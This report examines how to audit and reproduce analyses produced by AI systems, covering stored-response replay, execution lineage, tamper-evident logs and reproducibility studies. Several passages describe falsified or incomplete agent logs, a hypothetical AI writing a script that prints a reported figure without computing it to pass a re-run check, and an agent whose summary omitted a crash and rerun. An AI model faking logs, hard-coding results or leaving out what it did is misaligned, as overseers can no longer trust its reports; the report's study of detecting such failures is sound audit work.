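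For an agent, the record must also include what its tools returned. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that replays agent runs from stored model responses. The system made no live model calls in any of ten test scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because it had no stored tool responses to substitute. Stored labels also reproduce the result even if they are wrong or the model never produced them.

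Pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model, so that another run uses the same one. This works only while the provider offers that version. Of the four models Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. A ministry can avoid this dependence on providers by keeping its own copy of an open model.

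Anyone who pays another company to run an open model can at least test whether the company is using the right one. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that sends 200 prompts, at a cost of less than 16 cents in fees, and compares the answers with those from a local copy of the model. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 services that were running the right model.

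If exact repetition isn't possible, the auditor can accept any result within a stated tolerance. She and the ministry might agree beforehand that a new run must give an effect within 0.3 points of the original. Choosing that number is hard. In Facchini's study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite universities by 0.71 standard deviations in one run and 0.88 five weeks later, with the same settings. With a tolerance narrow enough to catch a real fault, the auditor may also reject an honest analysis. Finding no significant difference between two runs isn't enough either, since a small or noisy test will often miss a real one. Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations for only five of GPT-4.1's nine effects, and a change of 0.10 for none of them.

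Re-running a sample costs less than re-running all 10,000 notes. If the official sends 500 of them to the model again and 490 get the same label, the agreement rate is 98%, and the rate for all 10,000 is probably between 96% and 99%. At 98%, about 200 labels would change in a full run. If half changed in each direction, the employment rate would stay the same, but if all of them changed in one direction, it would move by 2 points, more than the whole effect. She should therefore check which way the labels changed, as well as how many changed.

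A model can also repeat the same mistake every time. If it always labels unpaid internships as jobs, a second run will agree with the first, and someone has to label the 500 notes by hand to find the error. Stored responses and a hand-labelled sample are probably the best choice for most audits, because the official can then reproduce the figure exactly and estimate how accurate it is. Both can be used even if the original model is no longer available.

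### Execution lineage

Storing responses raises a further problem when someone revises the analysis. If the ministry corrects a few notes, which stored results are still valid? Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a method called execution lineage. As in an ordinary workflow, each step declares what it uses and can read nothing else:

```
label       notes.csv                        ->   labels.csv
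estimate    labels.csv, comparison.csv       ->   effect.csv
report      effect.csv                       ->   report.txt
```

Here a model carries out `label` and `report`, and ordinary code carries out `estimate`. The software gives each step an identity, which is a hash (a checksum) of three things:

```
identity of a step  =  hash( the step's specification,
                             its own inputs,
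                             the identities of the steps it depends on )
```

The specification includes such things as the prompt and model settings. Before running a step, the software works through the following:

1. It calculates the step's identity.
2. It looks for a stored result with the same identity.
3. If it finds one, it restores that result without calling the model.
4. If it doesn't, it runs the step and stores the new result.

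If the official changes only the prompt for the report, the identities of `label` and `estimate` stay the same, so the software reuses their results and runs only `report`. If she corrects one of the notes, `label` gets a new identity. The identity of `estimate` includes that of `label`, so it changes too, as does the identity of `report`, and all three steps run again. PROV-AGENT records similar links for people to query afterwards, whereas this software uses its links to determine which steps to run.

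The identity covers only information available to the software. If the provider changes the model but keeps its name, the identity stays the same and the software keeps the old labels. This helps reproduce the original figure, but it won't alert anyone to the change.

Rosen and Rosen, who work at the company ThruWire, tested the method on a memo about whether a health system should expand remote appointments. They used GPT-5.2 and ran each test three times. They compared the method with an ordinary agent that had to update the old memo using current sources.

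In one test, the researchers changed some staff recruitment material unrelated to the memo. Execution lineage left the memo unchanged in all three runs. The ordinary agent rewrote it every time and added irrelevant recruitment material in two of the three runs. When the researchers told the agent what had changed, it added such material in all three. Execution lineage used 382 input tokens, compared with about 11,700 for the agent.

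The other test added a requirement that the expansion not increase the budget in its first year. Every version of the memo included it, but with the ordinary agent, the memo and its supporting documents scored 0.50 out of 1 for consistency, compared with 1.00 for execution lineage. This time execution lineage was slower, at 74 seconds versus 31–39, because it also had to update the intermediate documents.

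The first result is partly true by design, since software that has a list of dependencies doesn't need to rewrite a memo when an unrelated file changes. Only the execution-lineage system received that list, and a mistake in it could make the system keep an outdated result. The sample is also very small, with two tasks and three runs of each. But the method would be useful to an auditor who wants to change one assumption, because she can keep the other model outputs fixed and see how the change affects the result.

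### Hashes, signatures and independent records

All these methods assume that the stored labels came from the model. The agent, or the company that runs it, could have invented them and logged 10,000 calls that never happened. A log written by the system under audit is therefore weak evidence of what ran.

Hashes and signatures solve part of this problem. If the official writes down the hash of `labels.csv` when she receives it, she can tell later whether anyone has altered the file. In a hash chain, each log entry also includes the hash of the one before, so changing one entry breaks every link after it. The log's owner could still change an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain, so someone else, such as a timestamping service or a public log, has to keep a copy of the latest hash. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved the contents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's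 system uses all of these, but he acknowledges that the key holder can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the "harness", the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log. They made one harness omit a model reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had altered the false log after the harness wrote it. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

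Logs can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent, a popular harness, rejected some of the model's tool calls and recorded neither the calls nor the rejections. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why better signatures can't fix this. If an agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any record outside its control, the records can't show that it took none. The same limit applies to the 39 estimates that the ministry never saw.

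Dai and colleagues add a second record that the harness can't alter. A separate program logs the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that run, and the files that change. An auditor can then compare the two records. Anything that appears only in the outside record was omitted from the harness's log, and anything that appears only in the harness's log was probably invented. This comparison exposed all 28 false logs. In a harder test, with the comparison rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no inventions in the 84 unaltered logs.

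The researchers also made a harness report to the model that a failed software test had passed. The messages and the log both contained the false result, but the record of the programs that ran showed the failure. The method still relies on whoever keeps the outside record. If that is the AI company, the official needs a copy from somebody else. In this study, the model provider had kept its own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched.

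The services that an agent uses can keep evidence too. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt for the request it received and publish the receipt in encrypted form in a public log. In the original example, the server that holds the employment register could sign a receipt containing the hash of the file it sent. If the agent failed to open the register and invented the records, there would be no matching receipt.

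Attested execution provides evidence of which program ran. A special processor runs the program in an isolated area, calculates its hash and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The official can compare this hash with the hash of the program she expected. If the hash also covers the model's weights, she can check which model labelled the notes, provided she trusts the manufacturer and the chip is secure. Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the chip, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one method takes several minutes per proof for a medium-sized model. At three minutes per label, proving 10,000 labels would take about three weeks on one machine.

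None of these methods can show that the data are real. An invented register also has a valid hash, and an attested program will calculate a result from it just as it would from a real one. A receipt from the register's server can show that the agent received the genuine file, but the file may still be wrong, for example because an employer registered someone who never started work.

To check this, the official has to use evidence from outside the computer. Zhao and colleagues point out that financial auditors already distinguish between whether recorded events happened and whether the record includes every event. The official could choose 50 people whom the register lists as employed and ask their employers to confirm it. To find missing jobs, she would start from the employers' payrolls and look for those people in the register.

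## How often published analysis code runs again, and what changes when journals require it

Requiring AI systems to supply re-runnable analyses is only useful if the analyses do run again. The longest track record comes from human researchers, who have published code with their papers for decades. When other people tried to run this code, their success rates ranged from about 3% to more than 90%. Much of that gap arises because some groups calculated the rate over every analysis they found, while others included only those with data and code that anyone could download.

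### Notebooks

Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected notebooks from the GitHub repositories that biomedical papers mentioned. They wrote software to re-run the notebooks without human help, and most fell out along the way:

| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found on GitHub | 27,271 |
| Written in Python | 22,578 |
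| Listed their packages in a standard file | 15,817 |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

The 879 successes are 3% of all the notebooks, 6% of the 15,817 that the researchers tried to re-run, 8% of those whose packages installed and 73% of those that ran to the end. The 6% is probably the most useful figure for an auditor, because she can't know in advance which notebooks will run. More than a quarter of the notebooks that ran without an error gave different results, so it isn't enough to check that the code runs.

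An older study by Pimentel and colleagues (2019) found much the same. They collected 1.4 million notebooks of all kinds from GitHub. Of the more than 800,000 they tested, 24% ran to the end and 4% reproduced the original results, according to Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*.

Fixing by hand the small problems that stop an automatic run may not help much. Kashiwa's group tried this on notebooks from papers that the journal *Nature* published in 2024. They picked one notebook from each of 19 repositories, followed any instructions, and allowed up to an hour for errors that didn't come from the software environment. Only two notebooks fully reproduced. Two more might have done so with more time, since one needed a file from a very large dataset and the other hadn't finished running. With such a small sample, the true rate could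 plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. *Nature* requires a statement about code availability when custom code is central to a paper, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that the code will run.

The same researchers found that 29% of the notebooks in their larger collection contained no explanatory text. The text in the rest was mostly headings and descriptions of what the code did, and rarely gave the authors' reasons. An auditor who wants to compare the code with the stated method would often have to go back to the paper.

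In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) tried running 443 of the earlier notebooks, from 116 repositories, in containers. Their software identified the packages each repository needed, partly from the import statements in the code, and built a container that included them. This solved the installation problems in 64 of the 96 repositories that had them, but only 59 of the 443 notebooks ran without an error, and only 15 matched the original in every cell. The paper also reports a "success rate" of 71.5% for the 303 notebooks without a package list. That figure must measure something other than running without an error, because at most 59 of those notebooks did so.

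These containers were reconstructed years after the analysis. An import statement names a package but not its version, and every container used Python 3.10, although some notebooks were written for Python 2.7. If the authors had saved a container at the time, it would have held the right versions. The result is therefore a fair test of repairing old notebooks, but it provides little evidence about analyses that come with a container from the start.

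The match rates are also low partly because the standard is strict. Of the 443 notebooks, 114 contained code whose output can change on every run, such as random draws or the current time. A cell that prints the date will not match when rerun on a later day, even if every estimate in the notebook does. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (Hossain and Koop, 2025) proposes scoring each output from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the original. Decimal numbers that differ by less than a billionth count as the same, as does text that differs only in spacing or capitalization.

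A score like this would reduce false alarms, but similar outputs can still support different conclusions. If the training scheme's employment rate changes from 54.2% to 52.4%, it falls by only 3%, but the estimated effect falls from 3.1 percentage points to 1.3. An auditor would do better to set a tolerance for the result that people will act on.

### Articles in the social sciences

SCORE, the programme that evaluated claims from the social and behavioural sciences, tested published findings rather than files. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske, Abatayo and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for 144 papers (24.0%), either publicly or on request. The researchers rebuilt the datasets for another 38 from source data. Analysts tested 143 of these 182 papers.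 They reproduced 53.6% precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

"Precisely" means that every statistic they compared matched the paper. "Approximately" means that effects were within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. If the ministry's 3.1 points came out as 2.8 because of a different package version, the result would count as approximately reproduced, but the 1.3 points the official got after restoring the early leavers would not.

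Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The accepted manuscript, which counts 145 tested papers instead of 143, gives these rates:

- With the authors' data and code, analysts reproduced 75.0% of papers precisely and 88.1% at least approximately.
- With the authors' data but no code, they had to write their own from the description in the paper. The rates fell to 43.2% and 72.9%.
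- With only the source data, they also had to rebuild the dataset. They reproduced 11.0% precisely and 38.1% at least approximately.

These rates are averages over papers, so a paper with three of its four claims reproduced counts as three-quarters of a success. When several teams tested the same claim, Miske and colleagues kept the result closest to the original, which slightly inflates the rates. Even when both data and code were available, only 62.6% of papers reproduced with little more effort than running the code.

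Some of the advantage of having the code may arise because careful researchers are probably more willing to share it. But the very low rate for source data is hard to explain that way alone. Turning raw files into a final table usually involves many small decisions about whom to exclude and how to combine records, and a paper seldom describes them all. In the ministry's case, one such decision is the line of code that drops 2,000 early leavers. An analyst who started from the register and the report would not have guessed it, and so would have failed to get 3.1.

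Analysts at least approximately reproduced 105 of the 600 papers, or 17.5%, when the denominator includes the papers without data. A determined auditor could achieve more, because the researchers left 39 available datasets untested and did not apply for access to restricted ones. Still, 17.5% is more realistic than 73.5% as an estimate of how much of this literature an outsider could check.

### Which failures automatic capture would prevent

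Software can record an analysis while it runs, including the package versions it loads and the files it opens. ReproZip, which Samuel and colleagues discuss, does this by tracing the program's requests to the operating system. Using a similar tool would probably have prevented many of the notebook failures. In the container test, 307 of the 384 notebooks that hit errors (80%) had a missing module, a failed import or a missing file. In Kashiwa and colleagues' sample, all 15 clear failures came from missing data files (11) or package problems (4).

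However, fixing one error can reveal another. In the first attempt on the 443 notebooks, missing files stopped only 26. Once the containers had fixed most of the installation problems, missing files stopped 93. So capturing the packages alone would have gotten fewer notebooks to run than the original error counts suggest.

The causes of failure look different in journals where many authors already supply their files. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, used AI-assisted software to re-run the regressions in 384 political science articles. In the March 2026 version, 147 articles were not fully reproducible. The software found no public package for 109 of these, and the data were restricted for another 24. Only 14 had usable files but still could not be fully reproduced. The software also repaired ten packages that would otherwise have failed or lost results, most of which lacked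 an add-on for the statistics program Stata or used outdated commands.

Taken together, the studies suggest the following:

| Cause of failure | Would automatic capture prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Missing, unlisted or outdated packages | Yes, if it saves the exact versions |
| Missing data files or scripts | Yes, if it copies every file the analysis opens and the owner allows sharing |
| File paths that work on only one computer | Mostly, if it preserves the folder structure |
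| Cells run out of order, or deleted | Yes, if it logs each run |
| Random numbers without a fixed seed | Yes, if it saves the seed or the random generator's state |
| Web services that need a password or later disappear | Partly, if it stores their responses |
| Restricted data | No, although it can record which file the analysis used |
| Paper and code give different numbers | Only if software also links each number in the text to the output |
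| Authors share nothing | No |

Capturing a record of the analysis works well when researchers would otherwise forget to save something, which seems to explain most of the broken notebooks. It can't make anyone share the record, and this was the larger problem in SCORE's sample, where three-quarters of the authors supplied no data. Even a complete record doesn't fix the analysis. In one article that Xu and Yang examined, the code ran but produced different coefficients from those in the paper, a discrepancy that a complete record would have preserved.

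The software also can't record steps taken outside the session. If an analyst deletes rows in a spreadsheet before the session begins, the record starts with the shortened file. An AI agent that does all its work in one monitored environment has fewer chances to make unrecorded changes, but it may receive a file that somebody has already edited.

### Before and after journals required packages

Journals first tried milder rules, such as *Science*-style "share on request" policies, which leave readers to ask for the materials. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) summarizes a 2018 test by Stodden and colleagues, who requested the data and code behind 204 papers subject to such a policy. They obtained materials for 44% and reported reproducing the findings in 26% of cases.

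Three leading political science journals went further under the Data Access and Research Transparency (DA-RT) initiative. They required authors to deposit their data and code in a public repository, and later published articles only after someone had run the code successfully. Xu and Yang sampled eight articles per journal per year from 2010 to 2025. Their software downloaded each article's data and code, ran all the code, and compared the coefficients, rounded to the same number of decimals, with those in the article's main regression tables. They counted an article as fully reproducible if every coefficient matched and largely reproducible if more than 80% did.

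According to the June 2026 revision of their study, the share of articles that were fully or largely reproducible rose from 20.8% before the journals adopted the DA-RT rules to 82.5% after. Both figures are weighted to represent all the quantitative articles in the three journals. Among the 254 articles with accessible packages, the unweighted share was 92.1% (234 articles).

The March version counted only fully reproducible articles and gave a smaller improvement, from 29.6% to 79.8%. The looser June standard should have raised the "before" figure, but it fell by almost nine points. Xu and Yang must therefore have changed more than the standard between versions, so either figure seems best treated as approximate. The improvement is very large in both versions.

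In one of Xu and Yang's examples, a 2017 article on vote buying in Colombia came with 25 Stata scripts, and the software reproduced 31 of its 35 coefficients. The other four depended on survey data that the author wasn't free to publish. Xu and Yang therefore class the article as largely rather than fully reproducible, although nothing was wrong with the code.

When a package was available, the median article took less than ten minutes to re-run and the most complex took about an hour, with most of that time spent downloading files and running the authors' code. When the authors had posted nothing, the software stopped in under two minutes. An earlier project, in which Xu also took part, took about four years to re-analyse 67 articles by hand. The new software processed those and 25 more within days. This comparison excludes the time spent developing the software, which also reused the earlier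 project's statistical tests.

The software can count an article as reproduced without checking its figures, descriptive tables or standard errors. If it had tested the ministry's report, it might have checked the 3.1 in a regression table but not the 54.2% and 51.1% in a descriptive one. It also searches all the coefficients the code produces for matches to those in the article. A few might match by coincidence when the code prints hundreds of coefficients and the article reports them to two decimals.

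### Deposit, verification and other explanations

Xu and Yang attribute the improvement mainly to verification, meaning that somebody runs the code before publication. The journals' dates and rates, from the March version, give this only modest support:

| Journal | Deposit required | Verification began | Before DA-RT | After DA-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American Journal of Political Science* | 2012 | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
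| *Journal of Politics* | 2015 | about 2021 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 2016 | about 2021 | 16.9% | 73.0% |

The *American Journal of Political Science* has verified packages the longest and has the highest rate. The *Journal of Politics* came within about three points of it, a difference well within the margin of error, even though it went without verification for more than half of the period after 2015. Nearly all the accessible packages worked, whatever the year, but before about 2015 many articles in these journals said that data were available when no usable data could be downloaded. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from authors supplying usable files at all. Verification may have helped, since authors who expect a check have more reason to include everything.

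Over the same years, public repositories became easier to use and researchers talked much more about reproducibility, so some authors would have shared their files without a rule. The journals introduced their rules at different times, but all three required deposit by 2016, so the study has no similar journal without a rule for comparison in later years. Older packages have also had longer to disappear. Of the 67 articles from the earlier project, 12 had packages no longer online, but the team had kept copies, and with these the software reproduced all 67. Part of the low rate before DA-RT therefore reflects lost files rather than authors who never shared them.

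SCORE instead compares journals with and without rules in the same decade. Miske and colleagues obtained data for 16.0% of papers from journals without rules on sharing or checking. The rate was 87.5% where journals required data, 66.2% where they required data and code, and 100% where they also checked reproducibility. Of the papers they could test, analysts precisely reproduced 40.3% from journals without rules and between 65.0% and 71.9% from the others. Journals that carried out checks did no better on this measure than those that only required sharing, but this is very weak evidence that checks add nothing, because only about two of the 62 journals were carrying out checks in 2018.

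The effect of journal rules is hard to separate from differences between fields. In 2018, 77.8% of the economics and political science journals had at least one of these rules, compared with 6.8% of the journals in other fields. Economists and political scientists may share more, and share better, for reasons unrelated to journals. They often use large public datasets, while psychologists may have promised their participants confidentiality. The journals that chose to adopt rules may also have already attracted more careful authors. Miske and colleagues describe the link between rules and reproducibility as exploratory and only suggestive.

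Xu and Yang compare the same journals at different times, so general progress could explain the rise, but stable differences between fields or journals can't. SCORE compares journals over the same decade, which makes general progress less of a concern and differences between fields and journals a serious one. Both find that far more authors supply data where journals require it. SCORE also found no clear improvement over time in the share of tested papers that reproduced, which is slight evidence against the idea that everyone's code was getting better.

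Mandates therefore probably greatly increase the number of analyses that an outsider can run. It is much less certain whether they also improve the code itself, and they could even make some packages worse. Miske and colleagues point out that a burdensome rule might lead authors to deposit files that nobody else can use.

Restricted data remain a problem even with strict rules. *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research* (2025) cites a study of articles in *Management Science* in which 95% fully or largely reproduced, but only 68% when articles with inaccessible data were included. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (2022), which describes how the American Economic Association verifies packages for its journals, says a check before publication may be the only one such articles get. The association's checkers also look at whether the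 package is complete and whether it documents where the data came from. The ministry's employment register is restricted in the same way, so its auditor would need access of the kind Reiss and colleagues recommend arranging in advance.

### Errors in code that reproduces

*Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* also warns that packages may be "reproducible, but wrong". Brodeur and colleagues organized checks of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports that more than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible. The researchers did not choose the articles at random, and the articles came from journals that enforce their data rules, so the rate is closer to the best that current practice achieves than to an average.

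*Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), an earlier version of the same project's paper, reports coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing packages and broken file paths. Since fewer than 15% of the results failed to reproduce, some of the faulty code almost certainly gave the published number, as the ministry's does.

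When the checkers tried other reasonable analyses of the same data, 72% of the originally statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. The median effect was 99% of the original.

These two results are compatible, because a finding can lose significance without getting smaller. Suppose the ministry's estimate of 3.1 points had a standard error of 1.4. The ratio of the two would be 2.2, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If another method of calculating uncertainty gave a standard error of 1.6, the ratio would fall to 1.9 and the same estimate would no longer be significant. The median would also be 99% even if a substantial minority of the effects had shrunk to almost nothing, as long as enough others had stayed the same or grown.

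More experienced teams found less robustness, which suggests that an audit's outcome depends partly on the auditor. Skilled auditors may know which assumptions are fragile, but they may also choose harsher tests. Robustness was not correlated with data availability, so officials shouldn't treat a complete package as a sign that the finding is robust.

Many packages also leave out the early steps of the analysis. Nearly all the articles came with cleaned data and the code that used them, but only about 30% also included the raw data and the cleaning code. If the ministry's package began with `people.csv`, which already leaves out the early leavers, the official could reproduce 3.1 with a correct script and not learn that 2,000 people were missing. A useful rule would therefore include the SEED advice to script every step from the raw data.

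### What the human record can say about AI output

All these studies tested work by people. *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence* cites an attempt to reproduce the 30 most-cited AI studies, with an average success rate of 50.0%. Human researchers did those studies about AI, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often analyses written by AI reproduce.

The low rates for notebooks probably understate how often AI-generated analyses would run again under a rule requiring it. Most people who wrote the notebooks had no obligation to make them run elsewhere, and researchers tested many of them years later. An auditor who receives an AI system's analysis the week it is produced faces fewer outdated packages and missing files. The system's environment can also capture the records automatically and re-run the whole analysis in a clean container before anyone sees the report.

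The high rates from political science may be a better guide to what a mandate could achieve, although the conditions differ. The researchers wanted to publish in a few prestigious journals, which could refuse an article until the code worked. Most officials who receive an AI-generated report have no editor to enforce that condition. The articles also used fairly conventional regressions, and Xu and Yang left out very long computations. An AI report that depends on thousands of calls to a hosted model would be harder to repeat unless the system had stored the responses.

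Some causes of failure have little to do with who wrote the code. Confidential data remain confidential when an AI system analyses them. SCORE found that analysts struggle to rebuild a dataset from a written description, and this should apply to AI-written reports too. AI-written code can also produce the same results when re-run and still be wrong.

The error rates found in human research do not carry over to AI-generated analyses. Brodeur and colleagues' figure of about a quarter reflects the mistakes that economists and political scientists make and their colleagues notice. An AI system might make fewer typing errors but misunderstand a variable more often, or repeat one mistake across a thousand reports. It can also try many more versions of an analysis than a person would, so its findings may not stay significant at the same 72% rate.

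People and AI systems may respond differently to having their code re-run. A researcher who knows that a journal will re-run her code usually has to tidy it up. An AI system rewarded for passing the same check could write a script that prints the reported result, such as 3.1, without computing it, and the script would pass.

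## What checks of AI-produced analyses have found

Checks of analyses written by AI systems are newer and much smaller than checks of human research. Most test whether the results are right rather than whether the code runs again.

### Kosmos

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, already supplies much of what the proposal would require. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and for up to 12 hours it directs agents that analyse the data or search the literature. It then writes reports in which every statement cites a notebook or a paper. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025).

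They took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The experts judged each type of statement differently. For a statement about the data, they wrote their own analysis of the same dataset, and the numbers didn't have to match exactly as long as the central claim held. For a statement about the literature, they looked for support in published papers. For a synthesis, which combines several results into an interpretation, they received a summary of the context, assumed it was correct, and decided whether the conclusion reasonably followed.

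The experts had instructions not to use the links in the reports, and no access to Kosmos's notebooks or the papers it cited. The study therefore measures how accurate the statements are, not whether having the notebooks helps a reader find the inaccurate ones. Mitchener and colleagues call the 85.5% "reproducible", but the experts didn't re-run Kosmos's code, so this is not a rate of computational reproducibility. It is closer to a measure of robustness, with a loose standard for agreement.

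One refuted statement came from a study of mouse brains. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between carnosine and the proportion of certain fats in a group of mice kept warm. The expert found only a weak, non-significant correlation (p about 0.3) and thought the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. With only five mice in the group, one or two swapped values could easily have this effect. Re-running the notebook would presumably produce the same strong correlation, but reading it might show where the values got mixed up, which the expert could only infer.

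The fault in a refuted synthesis from the same study was instead in how Kosmos interpreted the data. The fats made up 31.0% of the total in mice whose bodies had cooled and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as a change that could help protect the brain at low temperatures. The expert doubted that such a small difference meant much, especially since the untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%. The expert already had all three figures, so the code would have added little.

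Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos does worse on syntheses because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The sample included only 19 syntheses, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The 57.9% figure may also be too high, because a synthesis that followed logically from a mistaken analysis would still pass.

A typical run produces 75 to 100 claims. If 79.4% are accurate, about 15 to 20 are wrong, and the reader doesn't know which. The links show where each claim came from, but Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate.

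The prompts also contain information that a report might leave out. The prompt for a run on solar cells included a warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a performance measure from the raw data, and an instruction to prefer the values in a summary table unless it could explain the discrepancy. An auditor with the prompt would learn that a person had corrected an earlier attempt. For three of the seven discoveries in the paper, preliminary runs had produced different results depending on how the researchers prepared the data.

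### Testing one model's description with another

An auditor also needs to know whether the text describes the method completely. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science*, propose an automatic test for this, called AIRepr:

1. An "analyst" model receives a question and a dataset. It writes a description of its method, the code and a conclusion.
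2. An "inspector" model receives the description and a few details such as the file names, but not the code. It writes its own code from the description.
3. If the two programs give the same result, the analysis passes.

Zeng and colleagues call an analysis "reproducible" if it passes their check. This differs from computational reproducibility because the inspector never runs the original code. The check is more like the SCORE tests in which analysts had the original data but had to write their own code.

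In the ministry's case, an inspector with only the report would probably include the early leavers and so fail to get 3.1, which would alert the official to the missing step.

Zeng and colleagues tried the method on 1,032 questions from three collections, using five models from 2024 and early 2025. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for a description complete enough for a person to repeat the analysis. In a third version, the model redid any analysis that had failed the inspection. On DiscoveryBench, the hardest collection, the share that passed rose as follows:

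| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for a complete description | Second attempt after a failed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| o3-mini | 55.2% | 60.3% | 71.6% |

Accuracy improved less. On another collection, QRData, GPT-4o answered 48.9% of questions correctly with the ordinary prompt, 50.9% when it had to describe its method fully and 51.2% with the second attempt. o3-mini's figures were 58.5%, 62.1% and 59.5%. Accuracy on the analyses that the models redid rose by about 4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain may come from having another try, because the study did not test retries without the inspector's feedback.

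Analyses that passed were more often correct than those that failed. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that reproducibility improves accuracy. Results were also better when the prompt asked for a complete description, which gives their view some support, but easy questions probably explain part of the correlation. Two models are more likely to agree on an easy question, and the first model is also more likely to get it right.

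Passing the test is weak evidence that an answer is correct. On DiscoveryBench, 71.6% of o3-mini's analyses passed in the best case, but no combination of model and prompt got more than 35.6% of the answers right. At least half of the analyses that passed must therefore have been wrong. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that both models can make the same mistake. However, they counted only the benchmark's own answer as correct, and some questions may have more than one defensible answer.

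Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the five models on the easiest collection, at 80.6%, but only about half of its analyses passed the test. It often reached the right answer without describing its method well enough for another model to follow. Two experienced human analysts spent about 120 hours each on the DiscoveryBench questions. They got 66.5% of the answers right, and the same share of their analyses passed.

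Another prompt let the models run their code, look at the result and revise it over several rounds, as agents do. This produced the highest share of code that ran, but sometimes worse descriptions. Llama 3.3's pass rate on DiscoveryBench fell from 23.9% to 13.0%, probably because its final description referred back to earlier ones instead of repeating the steps. An auditor who received only the last script and its description would therefore miss part of the method and might need the trace log to recover it.

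### Silent errors in a clinical analysis

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, looked more closely at the code. They chose a published study of 7,802 eyes treated with injections for an age-related disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The original researchers had released their data and script, so Wu and colleagues knew what results to expect.

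The researchers gave the data to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Chat, Code and Cowork, the most autonomous of the three versions. In nine runs the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine it received the outcomes to study, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the last nine it received a detailed plan to follow. Of the 18 runs that included an analysis, 17 produced results.

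The published analysis of one outcome, the time an eye took to reach 70 letters on a standard eye chart, included 5,978 eyes. When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794. Those runs dropped 184 eyes because they used a strict inequality (`<` or `>`) where the published analysis included the boundary (`<=` or `>=`). The difference did not crash the code, and the median time to reach 70 letters was about 2.03 years in every completed run, so a reader who checked only the median would not have noticed.

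All six Chat and Code runs made this mistake in the same way, so their agreement did not show that they were right. In a separate test, the model could recall the published figure of 5,978, but its reports gave the 5,794 that its code had produced.

The code also departed from the plans. In one Cowork run, the agent's plan correctly left the number of injections out of the statistical model, but its code included it. The run gave a hazard ratio of 1.329, while the published ratio was 1.434, meaning that eyes starting with five more letters reached the target at a 43% higher rate. The plan was one of the two best in the study, and the other led to a script that crashed. The least detailed plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes.

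After the researchers gave the agent a detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs now included the right number of eyes. But the agent still put the number of injections in the model, although the researchers had told it not to in the plan and explained why. The hazard ratio came out between 1.22 and 1.26 in four runs and was almost exactly right in the other four. An auditor who compared only the numbers would have passed those four, even though their code didn't follow the plan.

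In one of these runs, the agent used Python instead of R and divided the patients' records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This inflated a measure of how well the model ranked the eyes from 0.749 to 0.867. The run also reversed the direction of another result, and the agent reported that better vision at the start was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision. An eye specialist might have doubted this immediately, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

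The numbers in the reports nearly always matched the agent's output, so links from each number to its source, like those in data-to-paper, probably wouldn't have caught most of these errors. In one notable case, a script crashed and the agent fixed the problem and reran the analysis, but didn't mention this in its summary. An auditor given the first script and the final results would have found the mismatch as soon as she ran the script.

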